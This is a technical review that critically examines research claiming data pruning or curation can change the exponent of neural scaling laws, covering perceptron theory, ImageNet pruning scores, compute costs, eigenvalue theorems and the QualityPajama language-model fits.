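The evidence for an exponential law in real networks is weaker. The researchers trained 300 more networks on SVHN near the best combinations of pool size and retained fraction, and an exponential fitted the results much better than a power law. But they compared only these two shapes for a real network. For the main SVHN plot, they also subtracted a floor of 1.1% error from every curve, and subtracting slightly too much makes a power law bend downwards on logarithmic axes, as an exponential does. The decline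 in error also cannot continue for long in any of these datasets, because the retained fraction can fall only while there are more images to discard, and the pool cannot be larger than the dataset. The researchers suggest that larger pools would show even better scaling, but they did not forecast the result of a larger run and then check it.

Pruning worked even better on networks pre-trained on other images. A vision transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on only 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or outperformed one fine-tuned on all of it. In the theory's terms, pre-training had already put the boundary in roughly the right place. Pruning the pre-training data also worked. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ResNets pre-trained on half of ImageNet matched those pre-trained on all of it. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and is an easier task than ImageNet, so this result does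 not show that half of ImageNet was redundant for ImageNet itself.

### Comparing the scores on ImageNet

Because the score matters so much in the theory, Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores on ImageNet. They kept the hardest images under each score and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of test images whose correct label is among the network's top five predictions. A network trained on the full dataset reached 90.8%. The table lists most of the ten scores.

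| Score | What makes an image hard | Accuracy with 80% kept | With 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | The network labels it correctly only after training on it | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Ensemble active learning | A large group of networks is uncertain about it | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Forgetting | The network learns and unlearns it repeatedly | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| EL2N, one probe | The error is large early in training | 90.3 | 88.5 |
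| DDD | Many of ten different networks misclassify it | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| Influence (maximum) | It strongly affects predictions on test images | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Supervised prototypes | It is unlike the average image of its class | 90.5 | 88.9 |
| Self-supervised prototypes | It is unlike the centre of its nearest cluster | 90.5 | 88.5 |

With the best scores, the researchers could drop 20% of ImageNet with no measurable loss in accuracy. Retraining the same network changed its accuracy by about 0.5 points in either direction, so the differences between 90.5%, 90.7% and 90.8% are within the noise. Pruning never beat training on the full dataset, whichever score was used, and accuracy was clearly lower when only 60% of the images were kept. The 60% of images that memorization ranks hardest gave about the same accuracy as a random 70%, so each kept image was worth roughly 1.2 random ones. This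 reduction is useful but far smaller than the perceptron theory allows with an accurate score. The researchers note that ImageNet may be unusually difficult to prune because its makers had already removed uninformative images.

The paper introduces the self-supervised score, which ranks each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. The images are grouped into about 1,000 clusters using the internal features of an existing network trained without labels. Using ten times more or fewer clusters had little effect on accuracy. The score performed about as well as memorization until only 70–80% of the images were kept, and it took far less computation.

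Every score except random selection removed far more images from some classes than from others. In many classes nearly every image counted as easy, so pruning left those classes almost empty. The researchers corrected this by keeping at least half as many images in each class as equal pruning across classes would have left. With 80% of the data kept, the self-supervised score averaged about 90.1% without this correction and 90.5% with it. The correction uses class labels, so a developer pruning unlabelled data would need a substitute, such as balancing the clusters.

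### The pool and the score also cost something

In the perceptron theory, error falls exponentially with the number of kept examples, but the result is different when error is plotted against other quantities. By the rough calculation above, each halving of the error requires a fixed number of additional kept examples and a retained fraction half as large. The pool size is the number of kept examples divided by that fraction, so it must slightly more than double. As a function of pool size, the error therefore follows the old 1/P law, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor that makes it slightly worse.

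A student trained on the entire pool would do about as well, because in the theory the student learns the boundary with the widest margin, and examples far from the boundary do not affect the result. Discarding them saves training time but adds no information.

In some situations, it makes sense to measure scaling by the number of examples kept. If people have to label every training image by hand, a difficulty score that works without labels can prune the pool before they start. If a developer trains many models on the same selection, the compute used for scoring is spread over all of them. Sorscher and colleagues propose "foundation datasets" for this purpose. For a single training run, however, scaling should be measured against total compute, including the compute used for scoring.

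On CIFAR-10, scoring the images took as much compute as training one network on the full pool. To compute EL2N, the researchers trained ten probes on the full pool for 20 epochs each, or 200 epochs in total. They then trained each final network for 200 epochs on the pruned data. If a developer keeps half the images, scoring them and training one network takes the equivalent of 300 full epochs, compared with 200 without pruning. With two final networks, total compute is the same as without pruning, and a third brings a saving. If the developer keeps 75% of the images, the totals match at four networks. On SVHN the probes needed 40 epochs each, which doubled the compute for scoring. The 4-epoch probes would have needed a tenth as much, but the power law returned when they were used.

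In general, if scoring an example costs s and training on it costs t, the total cost of keeping D examples is

D·(t + s/f)

As f shrinks, the second term dominates because the developer must score 1/f examples for each one kept. The next table shows this for an idealised learner. With random selection, the learner reaches a given error with 1 million examples and needs twice as many for each further halving of the error. With pruning, each halving of the error requires keeping 0.5 million more examples and halving the retained fraction. Scoring an example takes 1% of the compute needed to train on it, and the score is always accurate. Compute is measured in units of training on 1 million examples.

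| Reduction in error | Random selection: millions trained on | Pruning: millions kept | Pruning: pool, in millions | Pruning: total cost | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 32-fold | 32 | 3.5 | 112 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,024-fold | 1,024 | 6 | 6,144 | 67 | 15 |
| 32,768-fold | 32,768 | 8.5 | 278,528 | 2,794 | 12 |

Under the exponential law, the number of kept examples hardly grows. While training uses most of the compute, the compute multiplier also grows, so the curve against total compute is steeper over that range. Once scoring uses most of the compute, the multiplier stops growing. A score that takes less compute would delay this point but not remove it, because the multiplier can never exceed t/s, which is 100 here. Pruning also needs up to 8.5 times as many raw examples as random selection, which matters to a developer who is running out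 of data. The example leaves out the resources needed to make the score accurate.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a simulation that counts the compute each selection method uses. Methods that need little compute, such as matching words, did best on small compute budgets, and scoring by perplexity could do better than them on medium ones. The method that needs the most compute, which uses gradients from a model, could be worthwhile only when training took much more compute than scoring, for instance because the final model was much larger than the one that did the scoring.

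Sorscher and colleagues also plotted the perceptron's error against compute and found exponential savings. But they measured only the time to train the final student, which grew in proportion to the number of kept examples. For ResNets, they found that networks trained on pruned data converged in about as many epochs as those trained on the full dataset. They describe this as preliminary evidence of savings.

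It is also unclear how long the ImageNet networks trained. According to one appendix, every network in the scaling experiments trained for the same number of steps, so training on 10% of the images used as much compute as training on all of them. According to another, the number of epochs stayed constant, so compute fell with the size of the dataset. The choice has some effect on accuracy. In one test with 80% of ImageNet, training for the same number of epochs gave 90.2%. Restoring about half of the missing steps gave about 90.5%, and restoring the rest brought no clear gain. If the scaling runs used the same number of steps, their steeper curves show savings in distinct images but not in training compute.

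### Larger pools, synthetic images and text

Later researchers have found it easier to get gains from selection than to get exponential scaling. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score generally fails when about 30% or less of the data is kept, which is where the exponential law would have to hold. By contrast, *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports that training on harder computer-generated images matched the accuracy of ordinary generation with 7.5 times less data on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and exceeded it with 20 times less on the full 1,000 classes. These ratios come from different tasks, so they do not show whether the advantage grows with scale on either. The paper also found that selecting too strictly made results worse. A generator can keep producing images, so the pool has no fixed limit,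 but each image still takes compute to produce.

In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to language models. Their pool was 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, already filtered with simple rules to remove obvious junk. They ranked passages by perplexity, EL2N and memorization, kept between 10% and 70% from the bottom, middle or top of each ranking, and trained models with 124 million parameters.

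Keeping the middle of the perplexity ranking worked best. The middle 50% lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with the full pool, and the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the improvement was about 1.5%. These gains are only 0.01 to 0.015 nats of loss. EL2N and memorization did about as well as random selection. Keeping the easiest passages consistently worked poorly, as the perceptron theory would predict for a large pool, but keeping the hardest did not work best. One likely reason is that the theory has no noise, so every hard example has a correct label and lies near the true boundary, whereas a web passage can have high perplexity because it is garbled.

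Marion and colleagues also confirmed that a better scorer helps. Rankings from a 52-billion-parameter model led to a perplexity 2.2% lower than the best result with a 124-million-parameter scorer. But scoring with the larger model took far more compute than training the models on the selected data. Scoring a token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, so scoring the pool took about 8 × 10^20 FLOPs. That is about 32 times the 2.5 × 10^19 FLOPs used to train a small model on 33 billion tokens. Even for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scoring took about 12 times as much compute as training. This compute is easier to justify when the scorer already exists and many developers use the selection, or when the final model is very large.

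The pruned runs saved no training compute either. Every small model trained for the same number of steps, so training on half the pool meant almost nine passes over the data, compared with 4.4 for the full pool. The experiment also used only one pool size, so it cannot show whether pruning changes the exponent.

### The claim in 2026

Ari Morcos, a senior author on *Beyond neural scaling laws*, has helped keep the idea of a changed exponent in circulation. In *Data Quality is the Compute Multiplier*, a talk at an engineering conference, Morcos (2026) summarised the paper by saying that well-chosen data can bend the scaling law: "You can change the exponent." Morcos is chief executive and co-founder of DatologyAI, which curates training data for other developers. He described the paper as the company's proof of principle, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The published write-up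 of the talk adds that the pruning results are conditional and do not mean that any filter will improve every model.

Under the exponential law in the perceptron, the number of kept examples can grow slowly while the pool and the compute needed to score it grow quickly. Data, compute, time and money are therefore not interchangeable on the horizontal axis of that learning curve, although his talk treated them as if they were.

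The new results Morcos presented are mostly improvements at a given budget. Curating a vision-language model's data raised its accuracy by about 14 percentage points with everything else unchanged. He also reported roughly matching a public model, Qwen3.5-4B, with 145 times less training compute, but different developers built the two models, so their data were not the only difference. Neither comparison gives a fitted exponent.

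The closest thing to a scaling test in the talk used multilingual models. A line through two small models trained on curated data passed close to Trinity Large, which was also trained on curated data, with about 50 times as much compute. This suggests that developers can predict the results of curated training from small runs. Morcos did not present a line for uncurated data over the same range of compute, so the result does not show that curation makes the slope steeper.

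## Proofs about what data selection can change

Most theories of scaling derive the exponent from the structure of the data, so changing the data might change the exponent. In some of them, the data lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the raw inputs. On a surface of d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks with dataset size D as D^(−1/d), so a higher dimension means a smaller exponent. Other theories split the data into patterns called modes and rank them by eigenvalue, which measures how strongly a mode appears in the data's covariance or in the model's kernel (a function that rates how similar two examples are). Models learn the modes with large eigenvalues first. *Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics* (Zhang and Du, 2025) gives a typical calculation. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−b), and the loss from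 not knowing the k-th mode falls as k^(−a). After training for time t, a model has learned about t^(ρ/b) modes, where ρ depends on how it trains. The loss from the remaining modes then falls as t^(−ρ(a−1)/b), so a smaller b gives a larger scaling exponent.

### A fixed score and an unlimited pool

In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou analyse pruning by score when the retained fraction f stays fixed and the pool grows without limit. The cutoff score then settles to a constant, so the method keeps everything in one region of the data space and rejects everything outside it. However large the pool becomes, the model gets no training examples from outside that region. Random pruning keeps examples from all regions, and a model trained on a random selection approaches the best model in its class.

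Ayed and Hayou's main theorem concerns two-class classification by a sufficiently flexible model. It assumes that some inputs can carry either label and that the score used to select examples depends on the label. Selection then changes the proportions of the two labels at those inputs, so the model learns the wrong probabilities. The theorem shows that when the fraction of data retained is below some threshold f₀, the model's error stays above the best achievable error even with unlimited data, which means that pruning raises the error floor in the scaling law.

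Another theorem shows that, for almost any score and any model, the method fails on some data distribution. The proof constructs such a distribution by placing most of the data where the score is unfavourable. This rules out a score that works on all data, but it does not show that a given score fails on a given dataset.

Neither theorem gives a value for f₀. The 30% figure comes from Ayed and Hayou's experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where three common scoring methods mostly did worse than random selection when less than about 30% of the data was kept.

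A simpler experiment shows how the failure happens. It used a million examples with random labels, whose probabilities followed a logistic curve. It scored each example by the gap between its label and its true probability, so the score had no estimation error. Selecting by this score kept informative examples near the boundary between the classes, but far from the boundary it kept only examples with the unlikely label. In a two-input version that kept 20% of the examples, the classes in the selected data appeared on the wrong sides of the boundary.

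Ayed and Hayou's remedy is to draw a tenth of the kept examples at random from the rejected ones and give those examples more weight in the loss. With 20% of the pool kept, each randomly drawn example counts 41 times as much as a top-scoring one. The error then approached its minimum again, and on average the method needed a third to half as much data as random selection. With 10% kept, random selection was better. Ayed and Hayou leave open whether such a correction could make error fall faster than a power law.

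The theorem about ambiguous labels does not apply to the perceptron theory of Sorscher and colleagues, in which every input has one correct label. Ayed and Hayou found that pruning appeared to beat the power law on a synthetic dataset with this property. On two non-linear datasets, one of them noisy, strict pruning did badly. For data with ambiguous labels, the theorem is a serious obstacle to exponential scaling, because the retained fraction would have to fall below f₀.

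### The eigenvalue theorem and its missing half

Zhang and Du conclude more broadly that no fixed selection rule can improve the exponent. They represent selection by giving each example a weight w, which is zero for discarded examples, averages 1 over the pool and never exceeds some constant C. Training on the weighted data changes the eigenvalues, but according to their Theorem 1, if the original eigenvalues fall as k^(−b), the new ones also fall as k^(−b).

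The proof needs an upper and a lower bound on the new eigenvalues. For the upper bound, Zhang and Du argue that no eigenvalue can grow more than C-fold. Their derivation has a gap, because it compares the two kernels point by point, which does not establish how their eigenvalues compare. The bound is still correct, because weighting the data means multiplying the kernel on both sides by √w, and a standard inequality shows that this increases each eigenvalue by a factor of at most the largest value of w.

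Zhang and Du assert the lower bound without proving it. They argue that because the weight is nonzero somewhere, infinitely many modes survive and the eigenvalues cannot fall faster than before, but this does not follow. Suppose half the pool has eigenvalues that fall as k^(−1.5), and the other half, which shares no features with the first, has eigenvalues that fall as k^(−3). The slower decline dominates, so b is 1.5 for the whole pool. A filter that drops the first half uses only the weights 0 and 2, which the theorem allows, and raises b to 3. After the theorem, Zhang and Du themselves remark that pruning can increase b by removing high-frequency modes, which contradicts the theorem as stated.

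The lower bound does apply if every example keeps some minimum weight, because the same inequality then holds in reverse. Ayed and Hayou's random draw meets this condition, but ordinary pruning does not.

A fixed, bounded selection rule cannot make the eigenvalues fall more slowly, but it can make them fall faster, which slows learning. Only the first of these claims is proven, and it counts against claims that selection improves the exponent. However, the proof concerns eigenvalues, and reweighting the data also changes the modes, so extending the result to the loss requires further assumptions.

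A simpler argument gives the same limit. Pruning a pool to a fixed fraction f and training on the result is one way of learning from the whole pool. If no method with access to the pruning score can exceed some exponent on the pool, pruning can't either. The pool is only 1/f times as large as the kept set, so pruning gains at most a constant factor. But it could still help a learner that makes poor use of raw data.

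### Selection that tightens as the pool grows

A weight that averages 1 and is zero on all but a fraction f of the data must be at least 1/f somewhere. This value is constant if f is fixed, but if f shrinks as the pool grows, no constant C bounds the weight and the theorem does not apply. The exponential decay in the perceptron theory depends on such a shrinking fraction, so the two results are compatible. Each fixed f gives a power-law line, and these lines are parallel. The curve of best results moves to a smaller f and a lower line at each scale, so it can fall faster than any single line. The perceptron's inputs also vary equally in all directions, so they lack the power-law eigenvalues that the theorem assumes.

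Zhang and Du find a similar exception for selection that changes during training. They consider an oracle that always knows which modes the model has learned, removes them from the data and scales up the rest by a factor that grows without limit. The number of learned modes then rises as t^ρ instead of t^(ρ/b). By their formula for the remaining loss, the exponent would grow from ρ(a−1)/b to ρ(a−1). An appendix gives ρa/b instead, but that calculation includes only the modes the model is just learning and omits the harder ones, which also contribute to the test loss.

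The paper presents the oracle as an upper limit that no developer can reach, because developers select examples and each example contains many modes at once. Scoring examples with the current state of the model may come closer to the oracle than scoring them only once, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure how close.

### When a subset beats the whole pool

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derive exact error curves for a setting much like the perceptron's. The inputs are Gaussian, and separate boundaries define the true classes, the training labels and the pruner's measure of difficulty. The learner fits the labels, +1 or −1, by least squares and then classifies by the sign of its output. As the input dimension and the number of examples grow together, the error approaches a formula that depends on the selection rule only through four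 averages, including the retained fraction and the mean squared margin of the kept examples. Across 15 simulated settings, the formula was off by 1.8% on average and always by less than 5%.

The researchers plotted the error for small and large pools, with accurate and inaccurate labels. Keeping only the hardest examples beat the whole pool in just one case, a large pool with accurate labels. The settings they list for the accurate-label plots cannot all be right: they put the pruner's boundary on the true one and also 60° from the labelling one, although those two coincide when the labels are accurate. The formula still supports the conclusion. With correct labels, a perfect pruner and no penalty on large weights, it gives these test errors:

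| Pool, in examples per input | Whole pool | Hardest 10% | Hardest two examples per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.44% | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.13% | 0.027% |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 0.042% | 0.0027% |

Training on the whole pool gives an error inversely proportional to the square root of the pool size, an exponent of 1/2. Keeping only the hardest 10% of examples divides the error by between five and six at every pool size, as much as making the pool about 30 times larger would, but doesn't change the exponent. The best choice for a large pool is to keep two examples per input, so the fraction kept shrinks in inverse proportion to the pool size. The error is then inversely proportional to the pool size, which doubles the exponent to 1.

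This improvement depends on a weakness of least squares, which penalises an output of 5 when the label is 1, even though the classification is correct. Easy examples therefore distort the fit. Sorscher and colleagues' perceptron ignores examples far from the boundary and already reaches an exponent of 1 on the whole pool. Here, pruning brings least squares up to the rate that a better learner gets from the same data without pruning.

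The result also depends on how accurate the pruner is. If the pruner's boundary is off by 10°, the formula gives an error of about 4% when training on the hardest two examples per input, no matter how large the pool is. Training on an entire pool of only 100 examples per input gives a lower error.

An appendix by Dohmatob and colleagues treats linear regression, where the target is a linear function of the N inputs plus noise of variance σ². Without regularisation, training on D kept examples gives an error of σ²N/(D − N), whichever examples they are. So when D > N, selecting examples by difficulty does no better than selecting the same number at random. Labels that follow the wrong linear function add an error floor that keeping a fixed fraction of the pool cannot remove. In some cases, keeping a fraction that shrinks as the pool grows can lower this floor.

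Wrong labels also change which examples are worth keeping in classification. An example is mislabelled when it lies between the true boundary and the boundary used to assign labels. Easy examples lie far from both, so their labels are more reliable and they become the better choice. The researchers tested this on ImageNet by having one model label the images and select among them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. The larger training set made the labels more accurate, so the experiment mainly tests label quality.

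Dohmatob and colleagues extend the explanation to language models that learn mathematical reasoning. In published results on AIME, a mathematics competition, a model trained on 1,000 selected examples scored 56.7%, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the base model is good at generating solutions to typical questions but poor at generating them for the hardest. This pattern fits their theory, but they applied the theory after the results were known, and the training sets differed in more than size.

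### Cutting off the rare part of the data

Selection can also make scaling worse. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied models that train on the output of other models. Those other models favour likely words, so rare material becomes rarer in their output or disappears. A filter that discards unusual documents could have the same effect.

Their simplest learner only memorises, so it answers correctly if it has seen the item before. The item of rank i appears with frequency proportional to i^(−s), where s is greater than 1. After D examples, the learner has seen most items with a frequency above 1/D, which are roughly the first D^(1/s) items. The unseen items make up about D^(−(1−1/s)) of the test data, so the scaling exponent is 1 − 1/s, or 1/3 for s = 1.5.

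If the training data contain only the k most common items, the error gains a constant term of about k^(−(s−1)), which again raises its floor. With s = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the curve flattens after about 30,000 examples, and an error of about 2.4% remains because the missing items make up that share of the test data.

The exponent changes if selection thins out the rare items instead of removing them. When the training frequencies fall as i^(−s′), the learner sees about D^(1/s′) items and the exponent becomes (s−1)/s′. With s = 1.5, raising s′ from 1.5 to 2 lowers the exponent from 1/3 to 1/4. This example has fixed, bounded weights, so it is another counterexample to the lower bound in Zhang and Du's theorem. The corollary in *A Tale of Tails* says that learning is slower when s′ < s, but its formula gives slower learning when s′ > s.

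If a developer favours rare items, so that s′ = 1.2, the same formula gives an exponent of 0.42 instead of 0.33. But finding enough of those items takes a pool of about D^(s/s′), or D^1.25, so the exponent measured against pool size is still 1/3.

A little original data is enough to restore the exponent. If a share π of the training data comes from the original source, the error starts to fall again after about k^s/π examples, with the old exponent and a higher coefficient. For k = 1,000 and a share of 2%, this happens at about 1.6 million examples. The error recovers fully when each question has one right answer. In ordinary text, several words can follow the same context, so a mixture that distorts their proportions leaves a permanent error.

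The researchers tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text and on text that earlier fine-tuned versions had generated. Adding data helped less when the data was generated, and even less after a second round of generation. Mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. A small transformer trained to find greatest common divisors stopped improving when trained on generated data and failed to learn some divisors. Generated data contains errors as well as gaps, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about filters.

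### Which assumptions decide the answer

Whether data selection changes the exponent depends on the learner, the accuracy of the score, whether selection tightens as the pool grows, and whether the test data are filtered too. Suppose a developer keeps only the 1,000 most common items in both the training and test data. In the memorising model with s = 1.5, the learner will have seen practically every remaining item after a million examples. Its error falls exponentially towards zero on the filtered test data but levels off at 2.4% on the original test data. Zhang and Du therefore count an improvement only if it appears on the original distribution. A developer who validates on filtered text could measure a steeper curve even though the filter has made the model worse at everything it removed.

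## Twenty-three versions of Common Crawl, one scaling law each

A filter can make scaling look steeper on filtered text while making the model worse elsewhere, so a fair test needs evaluation text that the filters have not touched. To run such a test, Ardalani and colleagues made 23 training sets from Common Crawl, trained more than 2,000 language models on them and fitted a separate scaling law to each set. They concluded that work on text quality changes the exponents as well as the coefficients. Their paper, which appeared at ICLR 2026, makes the most direct claim of this kind for language models.

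### The QualityPajama datasets

The researchers started with RedPajama-v2, a lightly processed copy of Common Crawl. They took English pages from 34 crawls, about 3 trillion tokens, and called the resulting suite of datasets QualityPajama.

Fourteen of the datasets come from a sequence of filters. The researchers first removed pages with offensive language, then pages with formatting faults, such as placeholder text or stray code. After that, the filtering split into three branches. One sorted pages by PageRank, which scores a page by the links it receives from other pages. Another removed duplicates, using four thresholds for how similar two pages had to be to count as duplicates. The third sorted the deduplicated text by average sentence length.

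For the other nine datasets, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote the pages as encyclopedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. The researchers used each kind of rewritten text alone and in two mixtures with ordinary Common Crawl.

The researchers trained models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 40 billion tokens of filtered text. For rewritten text, they used up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. No run repeated any training data. They tested the models on held-out Common Crawl text and on 16 parts of the Pile, a public collection that includes court opinions, books and medical abstracts. They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to over 100 runs per dataset.

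### The fitted exponents

The table shows the paper's constants for five filtered datasets. The datasets in the last two rows both start from the one in the third row. The final column gives the compute exponents implied by a second set of α and β values, which an appendix lists for the same datasets.

| Training text | A | α | B | β | Floor E | Compute exponent | From the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
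| Starting text | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Then only high PageRank kept | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Or exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

For the text without offensive pages, the compute exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.44 × 0.18 / 0.62, or 0.128. It varies much less than α does, because the smaller exponent has more influence on it and β lies between 0.16 and 0.18 in four of the five rows. The starting text has the highest β but the lowest α, which further reduces the variation. Still, a difference between 0.10 and 0.13 would matter if it were real, because halving the reducible loss takes about 1,000 times the compute at 0.10 and about 200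 times at 0.13.

Filtering did not generally raise the exponents. Removing offensive pages raised α and lowered β, and each later step lowered both. The two most heavily filtered datasets have lower compute exponents than the starting text. Taken at face value, these fits suggest that loss falls slightly more slowly with scale on cleaner text, and that the advantage of cleaner text comes from lower coefficients and, after deduplication, a lower loss floor.

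The appendix values cast doubt on the differences between filters. For the starting text and the deduplicated text, the compute exponents in the main fits and the appendix differ by 0.02 to 0.03, about as much as the best and worst filters differ within either set. The steepest dataset also changes, from the one without offensive pages in the main fits to the starting text in the appendix. Ardalani and colleagues do not explain why the values differ, but they may have averaged over different test sets.

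### What the curves measure

The paper labels its curves "test loss", which would normally mean nats per token. But for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, the formula and its constants give values that would be very high in nats per token.

| Training text | Model-size term | Data term | Total with floor | Logarithm of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 4.6 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
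| Offensive pages removed | 0.7 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 1.0 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Then only high PageRank kept | 3.9 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Or exact duplicates removed | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 |

The models choose among about 128,000 possible tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of ln(128,000), or 11.8 nats. A trained model with 1 billion parameters should have a far lower loss. The constants published by Besiroglu and colleagues, which Ardalani and colleagues used as starting values for their fit, give 2.6 nats for a model and dataset of this size. The totals make sense as perplexities, which are exponentials of the loss. Their logarithms, 1.9 to 2.5, are plausible losses in nats, and the paper's list of evaluation settings is headed "Perplexity Evaluation".

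But perplexity cannot be lower than 1, the value for a model that predicts every token with certainty. Of the 13 floors the paper gives for filtered datasets, 12 are below 1. Whichever unit is right, some of the constants are impossible.

Fitting perplexity instead of loss also makes it much harder to tell a shift from a change of slope. If the loss L follows the usual law, with its constants in nats, the slope of perplexity against data on logarithmic axes is

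d(ln perplexity)/d(ln D) = dL/d(ln D) = −β·B·D^(−β)

The coefficient B now affects the slope. With the starting constants (B = 2,085 and β = 0.366), the data term at 10 billion tokens is 0.46 nats, so the slope of the perplexity curve is −0.17. If a filter lowers B by 20% and leaves β unchanged, which is a pure shift in the ordinary scaling law, the slope becomes −0.13. A power law with a floor near zero fitted to this curve would have a smaller exponent.

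The example cannot show that this happened in QualityPajama, but the fitted exponents are about the size it would predict. Four of the five data exponents lie between 0.16 and 0.18, far below the starting value of 0.37 and close to the slope that an ordinary law would produce in perplexity. The later filters also produced lower coefficients together with lower exponents, as in the example. Refitting the same runs in nats would show how much of the difference remains, but the paper does not include such a fit.

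### Signs of an unstable fit

Datasets with higher exponents also tended to have higher coefficients. Ardalani and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which equals 1 when two quantities put the datasets in the same order. The correlation between A and α was 0.88 for filtered text and 0.93 for rewritten text, and the correlation between B and β was 0.96 for filtered text and 0.97 for rewritten text. They describe this as a tension, because a higher exponent helps but tends to come with a higher coefficient, which hurts.

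The fitting trade-off that makes scaling exponents hard to estimate would produce the same pattern, because an exponent that is too high can be offset by a coefficient that is too high. If the data term at 10 billion tokens stays fixed, raising β by 0.01 raises B by 26%. In the five fits, B varies almost tenfold while the data term at 10 billion tokens varies 2.4-fold. The correlation could also be real, because the steeper curves would have higher coefficients if all the datasets gave similar losses in very small runs and different losses in larger ones.

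The clearest problem is the floor, which the ordinary fit often put below 0.1. The researchers call this a collapse, and an appendix to the paper reports that it happened in 59% of 299 pairs of a training set and a test set. The rate was 82% in pairs with fewer than 30 runs and 26% in pairs with more than 45. It was above 90% for specialised test text such as code and academic papers, but at most 23% for films, books and web pages.

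The researchers also refitted subsets of the runs to see how much data a stable fit needs. When the training and test text came from the same source, the estimated floor collapsed unless the subset included models of at least 2 billion parameters and at least 5 billion tokens. When the training text came from the web and the test text was mathematics, the estimated floor collapsed in every subset. The estimate of α was unstable in 67 of 100 subsets, and only β stayed moderately stable.

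Comparing the two halves of the experiment suggests the same thing. The control dataset in the rewriting experiments was ordinary Common Crawl, and its fit has α = 0.38, β = 0.32 and a floor of 1.42, which gives a compute exponent of 0.17. The filtering experiments also started from largely unfiltered Common Crawl, but the fit for that text has a compute exponent of 0.12 and a floor of 0.35. No filter in the table changed the compute exponent by nearly as much as this difference. The two sources may not have been identical, and the test text may have differed. The length of the runs also differed, with a maximum of 200 billion tokens in one half and 40 billion in the other. Longer runs show more of the flattening, and fits with a higher floor also have steeper slopes.

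The training settings also distort the exponents. The paper lists a single peak learning rate, 0.0003, for all model sizes and a batch of about 1 million tokens for every run, so a run on 100 million tokens had only about 100 training steps. Porian and colleagues found that such settings raise the loss of small runs and make scaling look steeper. *Skaling*, from the same laboratory, avoids the problem by setting the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of model size and token count. In QualityPajama, the same settings applied to every dataset, so they should bias all the exponents in the same direction. They would create false differences between filters only if they affected some datasets more than others.

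### The stabilised fits

To check whether unstable fitting explains their result, Ardalani and colleagues repeat the fits in the appendix with a method that is less sensitive to outliers, and they add a penalty that pulls the floor towards a target value. They report that the datasets remain separated in the same way, which they take as evidence that the changes in exponents and coefficients reflect the data.

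The target estimates the loss that a model would have on the test text if it had learned the training distribution perfectly. In information theory, that loss is the entropy of the test text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the test text, which measures how badly the training distribution predicts the test text. The researchers cannot measure either quantity for whole texts, so they compute both from the frequencies of single tokens. Those frequencies ignore context, which makes the sum too high, so the researchers multiply it by 0.05, a factor they chose to match the observed losses. With an entropy of 10 bits and a divergence of 1 bit, the target would be 0.55 bits, or 0.38 nats.

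The penalty reduced the share of collapsed floors from 59% to 3%, which was almost bound to happen because it pulls the floor towards a value above the threshold for collapse. A floor of 0.38 is still impossible for a perplexity, and it is very low for a loss in nats, for which the researchers used a starting value of 1.8. If the floor is much too low, the exponents remain distorted even though the fit is now stable.

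The appendix scores each method out of 100, with 20 points for avoiding collapse. The ordinary fits scored 60 and the stabilised ones 71. If those 20 points are awarded in proportion to the share of good floors, they account for the whole difference. The stabilised method did predict omitted runs better in 98% of pairs, but those runs came from the same range of sizes, so they did not test extrapolation. Its predictions also remained uncertain, with a standard deviation at least as large as the predicted value in 16% of pairs.

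The evidence that the changes persist is a chart of the stabilised constants, in which the lines for different filters stay separate across the test sets. The appendix has no table of the new exponents and no uncertainty interval for the difference between two filters. The agreement between test sets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested the same trained models on all of them. If the small runs on one dataset went badly by chance, its exponents could shift on every test set. Repeating the runs with new random seeds and different samples of each dataset would be a better check.

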